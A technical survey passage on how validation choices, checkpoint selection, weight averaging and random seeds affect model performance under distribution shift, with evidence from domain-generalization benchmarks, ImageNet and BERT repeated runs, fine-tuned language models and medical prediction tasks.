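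The large gains on LOLv2-Real came from a difference in brightness between the training and test reference photographs. The test set is the last 100 images of the collection instead of a random sample, and its references are 14% darker than the training ones. In both runs, test-set selection picked the checkpoint at 2,000 steps, when the network was still producing pictures that were too dark. That checkpoint's validation score was about 3 dB below the best. Five runs of one network demonstrate this mechanism but don't show how common it is.

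Selecting on test data can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), one network scored 1.0 point below ERM when its checkpoint was chosen by validation on the training domains, and 2.8 points above ERM when its checkpoint was chosen on the test domain. The 2.8-point lead is overstated unless ERM's checkpoint was also the best on the test domain.

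Some researchers defend the oracle, or test-domain selection, as the more realistic rule. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody is likely to deploy a model without validating it on at least a little data from the target domain. This is reasonable where such data exist and every method compared has the same access to them. But the results then apply to developers who have labelled target data, who could also train on some of it.

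### Is leave-one-domain-out validation really worse?

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, dispute DomainBed's finding that training-domain validation works better. They start from a bound on a model's expected loss in a new domain. With n training domains, m examples in each, and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

expected loss in a new domain ≤ average training loss + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

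R_mn and R_n are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well a class of models can fit random labels. The terms with only n do not shrink when a developer collects more images from the same domains. A model meant for new domains should therefore be simpler than one meant for familiar domains, and a developer who validates on familiar domains will tend to choose a model that is too complex for new ones.

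The bound supports the direction of this argument but gives little information about the size of the effect. With three training domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require roughly 1,660 domains.

Li and colleagues then tested the idea with linear classifiers on top of a fixed, pretrained network. These classifiers have one main setting, the strength of the penalty on large weights, so the team could search its values thoroughly. They also used SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors whose domains are ten car models.

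| Dataset | Choice by held-out domains | Choice by held-out examples from the same domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

Validation on held-out domains gave similar or better accuracy and usually led to a stronger penalty, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues attribute DomainBed's opposite result to its search of only 20 random trials, which is few for a deep network with many interacting settings.

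Zaveri tested a related rule on networks whose last block was fine-tuned. The rule takes the 16 best of 64 combinations of settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out training domains minus the standard deviation across those domains. Zaveri designed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home and fixed it before seeing any results from Terra Incognita or SVIRO. On those two datasets it beat pooled validation by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better in five test domains and worse in nine, even though all 14 of its choices had better scores on the held-out training domains.

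The two studies are compatible. In Zaveri's experiment, retraining with a new seed changed accuracy with a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, so noise could easily hide a modest benefit. Training the linear classifiers added no such noise. Holding out a domain also changes the training problem, though less severely than on Colored MNIST. On Terra Incognita, each trial network learns from two domains and the final one from three. Li and colleagues make a good case when simple classifiers are trained on fixed features, but nobody has shown that it carries over to fine-tuned networks.

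Zaveri's results also show why a good overall ranking is not enough, since a rule can order the bad candidates correctly and still make mistakes among the few at the top. On Office-Home, average accuracy on held-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.98 with test accuracy, higher than that of pooled validation. Yet across VLCS and Office-Home, the settings it ranked first fell 2.1 points short of the best available, compared with 0.9 points for pooled validation.

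### Leaks that training-domain validation does not stop

A researcher can follow training-domain validation exactly and still benefit from information about the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point to the range of settings searched as a source of this information. If someone narrows the range after seeing test results, the later choice within it depends on those results, even if it uses only training-domain validation data.

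They recommend testing each trained model on several domains together, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. In one group of three domains from NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed against different backgrounds, oracle selection gained 1.26 points when used for one test domain at a time, 0.84 points with two and 0.72 with three. In one group from DomainNet, the gain was only 0.07 points with one test domain.

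Their other concern is that the ImageNet photographs and labels used for pretraining may resemble the test domain. On Office-Home, Yu and colleagues got 67.9% accuracy by training only the last layer of ResNet-50, and training the whole network lowered it to 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, training the whole network raised accuracy from 45.9% to 77.1%. A method can therefore score well on photographs by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, without learning anything general from the training domains.

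Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison of ten methods with a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on images without labels, and used two test domains at a time where the dataset allowed it. RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr, another method that seeks features common to all domains, fell from third to eighth. These changes look large partly because the scores are close, with only one point between fifth and tenth place. MMD rose from tenth to fifth, but Yu and colleagues had also changed the search range for its penalty, because its training loss did not fall with the old range. Its score on DomainNet went from 23.4% to 39.3%. A method's rank may depend as much on how the search range was set as on the selection rule.

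### Averaging instead of choosing

SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) came first in every comparison that Yu and colleagues made. It avoids part of the selection problem by averaging the network's weights from every training step within an interval into one model. The interval starts when the validation loss stops improving and ends when the loss has clearly begun to rise. With ResNet-50, SWAD averaged 66.9% on the five picture datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM. This gain of 3.6 points is about twice what ERM gained on the same datasets from oracle selection.

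Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the loss. In a flat region, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so a model there should degrade less when the data change. Their bound on the test loss still contains a term for the distance between the training and test domains, which averaging cannot reduce.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, use a simpler procedure. They start averaging shortly after training begins and continue to the end, so there is no interval to choose:

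average at step t = (θ_s + θ_(s+1) + … + θ_t) / (t − s + 1)

Here θ_t stands for the weights at step t, and s is the step at which averaging starts. One step is still chosen from each run by validation accuracy, but averaging makes that choice more reliable. On Terra Incognita, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy within a run ranged across test locations from 0.03 to 0.30 for ordinary checkpoints and from 0.52 to 0.90 for averaged ones. The weak correlation for ordinary checkpoints may help explain why ERM gained so much from the oracle on this dataset.

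Averaging did not solve the problem of choosing between separate runs, where the correlation remained poor. Arpit and colleagues therefore keep all the runs as an ensemble and average their outputs. Suppose one run gives the correct class of a two-class image a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%. Their losses, calculated as −ln p, are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. Averaging their raw outputs before converting them to probabilities gives 66%, with a loss of 0.41. The ensemble's loss can never be higher than the mean loss of its members, whatever the test domain. It can be higher than the loss of the best member, as it is here, but a developer without test data does not know which member that is.

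With ResNet-50, ensembles of averaged models reached 68.0% accuracy on the image datasets, about four points more than ERM. An ensemble of six networks needs about six times as much computation per prediction as the single network that weight averaging produces. The calibration-based rule in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* instead returns one of the saved checkpoints unchanged.

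D'Amour and colleagues object to averaging as a general answer to underspecification. If only some of the tied models behave as the application requires, the developer should state the requirement and look for the models that meet it, instead of averaging them with the rest. Averaging also does not help in a conflict. If every run on Colored MNIST relies on colour, their average will too. The good results on photographs suggest that the runs there make partly different mistakes, which averaging can cancel.

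### Current pretrained models

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a dozen methods and combinations of methods on the five picture datasets, starting each from a CLIP network. They also measured performance separately on the images that CLIP had matched poorly with their correct labels before any further training.

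| Method | All images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 65.0 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 51.1 |
| Weight averaging as in Arpit and colleagues | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 75.8 |

MIRO and CLIPood both keep the network close to its pretrained state while it learns from the training domains. CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points, so DomainBed's conclusion that nothing clearly beats ERM does not hold here. However, Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's inventors recommend instead of running a common search, so some of the gap may come from better tuning. They suggest that SWAD does worse than simpler averaging on the poorly matched images because it chooses its averaging interval by validation on the training domains and so overfits to them.

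ERM is also a weak baseline in this comparison, since it retrains the whole network. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), a CLIP network of similar size averages 69.0% over five datasets without any training on them, by matching each image to the class names. ERM does much better when it trains only a linear classifier on CLIP's features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that this version of ERM, with a large CLIP network, reaches 98.6% on PACS, the same as the best published result. *Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* compares methods across many pretrained networks, and only the paper's own method kept a clear lead over training just the last layer.

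*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses the older setup of ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. Its scores are therefore comparable with DomainBed's, but they give little indication of how the method would perform with networks such as CLIP. On PACS, a better method or selection rule could improve the large CLIP networks' scores by at most 1.4 points. There is more room for improvement on Terra Incognita, where CLIPood reaches 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a network whose training data included the test location.

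## Repeated ImageNet and language-model runs: does choosing on one shift help on another?

Many of the candidates on the photo benchmarks differed in their settings, and ordinary validation often ranked them well. Runs that differ only in their random seed are harder to choose among, because they tend to score about the same on in-distribution (ID) data. A developer could choose among them using shifted data, such as blurred photographs, but the data in deployment will also shift in ways that this set does not cover. In most experiments with repeated runs, the best run on one shift is little better than average on another.

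### The repeated-run protocol

In all their experiments on large networks, D'Amour and colleagues ran a complete training pipeline several times, changing a detail that should not matter, usually the seed. They confirmed that the runs had nearly the same ID score, then compared them on stress tests.

Different stress scores alone do not prove underspecification. If the ID score predicted the stress scores, the runs would not really be tied, so D'Amour and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between the two scores where they have enough runs. They also check that the differences in stress scores are large, for example by comparing them with the gaps between different kinds of model, and that sampling error from a limited set of examples cannot easily explain them. A pipeline that shows no such differences may still be underspecified, since a few dozen seeds produce only some of the models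 it could return.

### Fifty ImageNet runs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times from a single checkpoint pretrained on about 300 million other photographs. Their stress tests were ImageNet-C at full corruption strength and ObjectNet, which contains crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy and, in brackets, its standard deviation between runs. The gain columns use the expected-gain formula with a correlation of 1, so they show how much better a perfect choice among the runs would do than a random pick.

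| Images | ResNet-50 | Largest gain, 50 runs | BiT | Largest gain, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 0.2 | 86.2 (0.1) | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 5.4 | 55.5 (0.8) | 1.6 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 1.8 | 46.2 (1.9) | 3.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 1.6 | 51.5 (0.8) | 1.6 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 0.7 | 72.3 (0.2) | 0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 0.4 | 52.0 (0.5) | 1.0 |

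The expected maximum of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.25. Choosing among 50 runs with a perfect validation set of pixelated images would therefore add 2.25 × 2.4, or 5.4 points, and raise the expected accuracy on such images from 19.7% to about 25%. Choosing by an ID score that is uncorrelated with accuracy on pixelated images would add nothing, however many runs the developer trained. Sampling noise is at most about 0.2 points on 50,000 images, so it can explain little of the 2.4-point standard deviation between runs.

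BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption, but its accuracy still varied between runs. Its spread was two thirds smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and more than twice as large on low-contrast images. No one could have predicted from the ResNet-50 runs alone which corruption would separate the BiT runs most.

If a developer chooses a run on one corruption and deploys it on another, the formula uses the correlation between the two stress scores. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between corruptions, and every 95% interval included zero. If the true correlations are zero, the run with the best score on pixelated images should be about average on low-contrast ones.

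These intervals are wide, however. With 50 runs, a 95% interval around a correlation near zero extends about 0.28 in each direction, so the experiment could easily miss a correlation of 0.2, which would be enough for selection by ID score to gain about a point on pixelated images. Noise in the ID scores also lowers the measured correlation. If the true accuracy of ResNet-50 varies between runs by 0.034 points, as Jordan estimated for the smaller ResNet-18, noise makes up about nine tenths of the variance in its ID scores. Even a perfect relationship between true ID accuracy and accuracy on pixelated images would then appear as a correlation of about 0.3. Accuracy on ordinary and pixelated photographs may therefore be related, but a developer with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could make little use of the relationship.

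The ID ranking is somewhat predictive of ObjectNet accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71). With these values as the correlation in the formula, choosing by ID score would gain about 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT. The gains are small because the runs have similar ObjectNet accuracy.

Runs with similar accuracy can still disagree on many photographs. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread in accuracy with what they would expect if errors fell randomly among the runs. The spread on ImageNet was consistent with chance, but chance would rarely produce one as large as that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). Some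 runs therefore really were better on ObjectNet, though only slightly.

### A hundred BERT runs

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT-Large, a language model from 2018 with 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times on the same text and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times, changing only the seeds. The task was natural language inference, which means predicting whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out sentence pairs from the training genres.

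In the training data, sentence pairs that share many words are often labeled "implies", so a model can score well by counting shared words. The HANS stress test consists of pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer". A second group of tests alters ordinary examples, for instance by adding spelling errors or irrelevant phrases.

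| Stress test | Rank correlation with ID accuracy | Variance due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | 55% |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 36% |
| Negation | 0.17 | 48% |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | 31% |
| HANS | 0.07 | 16% |
| Antonyms | 0.05 | 42% |

Most of these tests also have a version with text from unfamiliar genres. Across both versions, the correlations with ID accuracy range from −0.07 to 0.43, so ID validation would help somewhat with misspelled text and hardly at all with the word-overlap shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues report intervals such as −0.14 to 0.27 for HANS. These are probably too narrow if they treat the 100 runs as independent, because each group of 20 shares one pretraining run.

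The last column is calculated from the paper's F statistics, which compare the variance between pretrainings with the variance within them. With 20 runs per pretraining, the share of variance due to pretraining is (F − 1)/(F + 19). This share is only 3% for ID accuracy but more than half for accuracy on misspelled text. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model many times will therefore miss most of the possible variation on misspelled text, and may never train a run that handles it well.

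The stress tests also correlate weakly with one another. In the gain formula, the correlation between two tests equals the share of the best possible gain on one test that a developer would get by choosing the run that scores best on the other.

| Choose the run on | Use it on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors, familiar genres | Spelling errors, new genres | 0.8 |
| Antonyms, familiar genres | Antonyms, new genres | 0.8 |
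| Negation | Word overlap | 0.5 |
| Negation | Spelling errors | 0.4 |
| Length mismatch, familiar genres | Length mismatch, new genres | 0.3 |
| Spelling errors | Antonyms | 0.2 |
| Any of the other tests | HANS | −0.1 to 0.2 |

Choosing a run using misspelled sentences should also work well for misspelled sentences from another genre, but it would not help on HANS. The negation and word-overlap tests both append an irrelevant statement to a sentence, which may be why they agree better than most. The two versions of the length-mismatch test make the same change to the text but still rank the runs quite differently, so a shared name is not a reliable sign that two tests will agree.

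D'Amour and colleagues found that runs varied similarly in their reliance on gender stereotypes. One of their tests measures how much more similar a model rates a sentence about a doctor, for example, to the same sentence about a woman than to the one about a man. They correlated this difference across professions with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between runs, and its rank correlation with performance on the main task was only 0.21. A developer could therefore look for a run that relies less on the stereotype without giving up much accuracy.

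This variation also affects comparisons between methods. On StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, the five pretrained BERT models differed by 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard differed by less, even though they varied in size, architecture and training data. Researchers who train each architecture once could easily mistake a difference between seeds for one between architectures.

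### Newer language models and other inference tests

Later results on larger models are similarly mixed. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They trained each model on a few dozen to 128 examples from one inference dataset, then tested its checkpoints on that dataset and seven others.

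Checkpoints with high ID accuracy tend to do well everywhere, which makes any two shifted tests look related. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predicted each shifted score from the ID score and kept only the residual:

e = shifted accuracy − accuracy predicted from the ID score

They then correlated the residuals for two test sets across checkpoints. This partial correlation is relevant to a developer who already uses ID validation because it measures what a shifted validation set would add.

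The partial correlation between two test sets followed no consistent pattern across models. It could be positive for one model and negative for another, and it did not become stronger in larger models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a shifted set that helped to choose checkpoints of one model will help with the next.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because several models scored close to chance on some of the test sets. For example, the largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. When accuracy stays near chance, the residuals are almost entirely sampling error, so their correlations could be positive or negative. Boglioni and colleagues also had only three runs for each model and dataset, and they tested only natural language inference.

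### When a small shifted set chooses worse than ID data

A shifted validation set can be a worse guide than ID data even when it contains the right kind of shift. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to recognize familiar attributes in unfamiliar combinations. For instance, a network trained on yellow apples and green bananas might have to recognize a green apple.

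They compared ways of choosing a checkpoint in more than 3,600 training runs on five image datasets. ID validation used 10% of the training images, so it included only combinations seen in training. The shifted set contained images of one other combination, which they had also removed from the training data. On average, test accuracy was 9.26 points below the run's highest when they chose the checkpoint with the best ID score, and 9.97 points below when they chose the one with the best shifted score. A weighted score that relied mainly on ID accuracy did not beat ID validation either.

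A single combination is probably too narrow a sample. A checkpoint can do well on green apples for reasons unrelated to small cubes, just as a BERT run can handle spelling errors but fail on HANS. Camposampiero and colleagues also note that models with good accuracy on new combinations usually fit the familiar ones poorly, so a rule based only on the new combination may stop training too early.

The advantage of ID validation is only 0.71 points, and both rules leave a much larger gap to the highest test accuracy reached at any point in a run. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that a better rule could still bring significant gains. However, that highest accuracy is partly due to luck, so no rule could recover the whole gap.

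### Differences that start in pretraining

Like BERT, the small language models in recent experiments depended on their pretraining seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The shifted questions mixed cities from both groups.

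The pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and after fine-tuning the median model answered 89% of the ID questions correctly. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included two of those 15, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than the pretraining seed. These accuracies are the highest each model reached during fine-tuning, so a developer without mixed questions to choose a checkpoint might get lower accuracy even from a good model.

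Yang and Park made the ID score more informative by adding a fine-tuning penalty for changes to the network's internal representation of the cities. Without the penalty, most models could fit the ID questions, if necessary by distorting that representation, and the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on mixed questions was 0.51. With the penalty, models with a poor representation failed on the ID questions too. ID accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and the correlation rose to 0.67. The penalty needs careful tuning, because a very strong one also prevents good models from generalizing.

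Repeated pretraining is expensive, so there is less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of 50 runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Yang and Park fine-tuned the two largest sizes on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

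Yang and Park also trained the worst 160-million-weight model to imitate the activations of a strong one in a late layer. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 40%, higher than any of the ten models had reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Identifying the strong model still requires shifted data. They do not know whether the same differences occur in much larger models.

### Choosing among fine-tuning runs and checkpoints

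Most developers start from one pretrained model and choose among fine-tuning runs and checkpoints, but the seed can still matter a good deal. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), rerunning the same recipe with different seeds produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error that studies usually report. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82 for five fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model. This was the most extreme case, and some of the spread came from randomness in generating the answers.

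Ordinary validation can find the better runs only if the runs truly differ enough. Jordan's BERT-Large runs differed enough for validation to be useful. In 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT-Base, however, true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. The top 15% of those runs on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

The same problem arises when choosing among checkpoints within a run. Chang and colleagues found no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. Using models with up to 14 billion weights, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

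Choosing with a larger validation set did not clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint either. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, increasing the set from 32 to 1,024 examples improved the choice by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.09 points (interval −0.06 to 0.22). Choosing by validation loss was 0.96 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues did not test a deliberate shift, so their results do not rule out a larger gain from shifted validation data.

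Validation loss works better in some other settings. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuned versions of two models with about 8 billion weights. In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and tuning method, versions with lower validation loss generally had higher judged quality. The relationship nearly disappeared in the other two, where the losses were close together. The flatness of the loss around the weights did not help to rank versions with equal loss. These versions probably differed more than the neighbouring checkpoints of one run, which would make them easier to rank. Judged quality also measures something different from exact answers to mathematical problems.

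*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found that validation loss was a poor guide for choosing checkpoints of agents, models that act in several steps, when they were trained to imitate a stronger model. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, while the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third pass or later. The loss measures how well the agent predicts the stronger model's words, given that model's earlier steps. In use, the agent has to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by having each one attempt held-out questions, which brings the validation data closer to deployment.

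Fine-tuning can also raise ID accuracy while lowering shifted accuracy. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), ID accuracy rises throughout supervised fine-tuning, but accuracy on shifted problems peaks early, for instance a fifth of the way through, and then falls. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the same early peak. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates, recovers some of the lost accuracy. ID validation would favour a late checkpoint in such a run, and keeping the last checkpoint would be no better. A developer needs shifted data to find the early peak, and the results of Boglioni and colleagues give little reason to expect that peak at the same checkpoint for every kind of shift.

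## Retinal, skin, kidney and genetic models with equal test scores

D'Amour and colleagues also applied their repeated-run protocol to four medical tasks. In each, models with similar in-distribution (ID) scores behaved differently in a stress test. It is less clear how much better a developer could have chosen, because three of the four pools had at most 15 models and one of the shifted sets had only 287 images.

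### A camera missing from the training data

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect it, changing only the random seed. They tested each network on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

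The AUCs of the ten runs varied more on the new camera. The small number of images would cause some of this, since sampling noise is about 3.6 times as large with 287 images as with 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether sample size alone could explain the wider spread and obtained p = 0.007, so it probably does not.

The runs also differed in calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the images given a 30% probability of disease show disease. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images, so two runs can have the same AUC and very different calibration. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability to a specialist will refer different numbers of patients depending on which of those runs it uses.

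Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, found a similar pattern on a larger outside set. They trained a network with four seeds on APTOS, a collection of retinal photographs, and tested each run on 1,744 images from another collection, Messidor-2. They measured agreement with the reference grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The four runs averaged 0.882 on APTOS, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on Messidor-2, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The Messidor-2 standard deviation is about twice the sampling error of a single run's score.

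The best run on Messidor-2, at 0.455, had the lowest APTOS test score of the four, at 0.873. A developer choosing by APTOS score would have rejected it. With only four runs and such close in-distribution scores, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

On Messidor-2, the best seed's kappa was 0.128 higher than the worst seed's. Boumeshed and colleagues also raised the best run's kappa by 0.128 by refitting the cut-offs between grades on labelled Messidor-2 images. In a separate comparison, skipping a contrast adjustment on the Messidor-2 images lowered kappa by 0.129. A developer who has labelled images from a new camera should probably check the preprocessing and the cut-offs before comparing seeds.

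### Skin types within an ordinary test set

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten runs of a model that recognizes common skin conditions in photographs. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds. They compared the runs by patients' skin type, on a scale from I (very fair) to VI (very dark) that reflects skin tone and response to sunlight. The variation between runs looked systematic for type IV (p = 0.03) but not for type II (p = 0.29).

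Overall accuracy can hide such a difference because it is an average weighted by group size. Suppose 10% of the test images show type IV skin. A run that is five points worse on those images loses half a point overall, and it can make that up by being 0.6 points better on the rest.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated skin types from the photographs and may have made mistakes. Such mistakes would mix the groups and tend to hide real differences between runs. The tests were also exploratory, and the statistical evidence is weaker than for the retinal model. Correcting for just the two tests mentioned here would double the p-value for type IV to 0.06. A developer who picked the run with the best type IV accuracy might get a better model for those patients, but the choice would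 be partly based on noise.

### Kidney alerts and the time of day

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. The models in the third experiment use a patient's hospital record to repeatedly estimate the risk of an injury within the next 48 hours. The record includes physiological data, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, and operational data, such as the time of day and which tests the staff ordered. A blood test at three in the morning may mean that a doctor is worried, but it may be routine at another hospital.

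D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a record in time order. The networks' in-distribution scores ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on the normalized area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more cases with fewer false alarms. They then shifted the timestamps in the test records and removed laboratory results to imitate a hospital with different practices.

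In this experiment, the same network, an LSTM (a common type), had the best average score both before and after the shifts. A developer who chose by ID score would therefore have deployed the best-scoring candidate for the altered records too.

The average score did not show which decisions had changed. Suppose a hospital issues an alert when a patient's estimated risk exceeds 10%. If moving the timestamps lowers a patient's estimate from 11% to 9%, the alert disappears although nothing about the patient's kidneys has changed. Another patient may move from 9% to 11% and gain an alert. Such changes can cancel in the average, so D'Amour and colleagues counted the flipped decisions directly. Most of the flips occurred for different patients, or at different times, in different runs, so the seed affected who would lose or gain an alert when only the hospital's routine changed.

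A network trained without the timestamp performed no worse on in-distribution data, so a developer could leave the timestamp out instead of searching for a run that made little use of it. This may not completely remove the network's dependence on the time of day, because the pattern of tests can still indicate it.

Other operational signals are harder to give up. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements…* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) used records from a Boston hospital to predict deaths after admission to intensive care. A linear model given only the number of times staff had recorded each measurement, not the values, reached an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.731 for SOFA, a standard severity score based on physiology. Removing the counts from a linear model with all the inputs lowered its AUC by 0.011. This loss is small but measurable, unlike the loss from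 dropping the timestamp, so ID validation would favor the model that keeps the counts.

In the same study, the choice of seed mattered a lot at another hospital, even though the test set there was large. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained five versions of a neural network that differed in inputs or training method, using five seeds for each. The versions were indistinguishable on the Boston test data. On 33,666 stays at a hospital in Bern, variation between seeds was about eight times as large as in Boston. When the team rebuilt each version's ensemble from subsets of its seeds, the same version did better every time in only 4 of 20 comparisons. The Bern data were enough to rank these particular ensembles fairly precisely, but not to rank the methods used to build them.

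### Genetic predictors in another population

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues built such scores for the pressure inside the eye, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so those in a cluster carry almost the same information, and researchers usually keep only one. The team made 1,000 predictors by varying which variant they kept from each cluster.

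The choice between neighbouring variants matters little in the population that supplied the training data, but their correlation can differ in other populations. Suppose that one variant affects eye pressure and accounts for 1% of the variation between people, while the predictor uses its neighbour. The neighbour accounts for 1% times the square of the correlation between the two. That is 0.9% in a population where the correlation is 0.95, and 0.25% in one where it is 0.5.

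The 1,000 predictors did about equally well on British people outside the training set, but their performance varied far more in a group labelled "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135. With this many predictors, the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.20, so the relationship is weak but probably real. By the expected-gain formula, choosing the predictor with the best score on British data would gain about 0.44 standard deviations in the other group, compared with 3.24 for choosing the predictor that does best in that group. The usual software rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data and no better than the rest on the "non-British" data.

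As with the ImageNet runs, sampling noise probably lowers the measured correlation. Even so, shifted data had the most potential to help in this experiment. Producing many linear predictors takes little compute, and both test groups contained thousands of people. The main reservation is that "non-British" is a broad label, and a predictor that does well for the group as a whole may do badly for some of its members.

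Published polygenic risk scores can also perform almost equally well in testing. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared two recent scores each for breast cancer, hypertension and dementia. At least 20% of the variants in the older score had no match or close substitute in the newer one, yet the AUCs hardly differed among white British participants. Research groups can therefore arrive at quite different sets of variants, and a test in one population gives little reason to prefer either score.

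### How large a shifted set has to be

A shifted validation set can be of the right kind and still be too small to rank the runs. If a model has accuracy p, its score on n images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points for 3,712 images and 2.1 points for 287. If two runs were scored on separate sets of 287 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 3.0 points, so sampling noise could easily hide a real advantage of one or two points.

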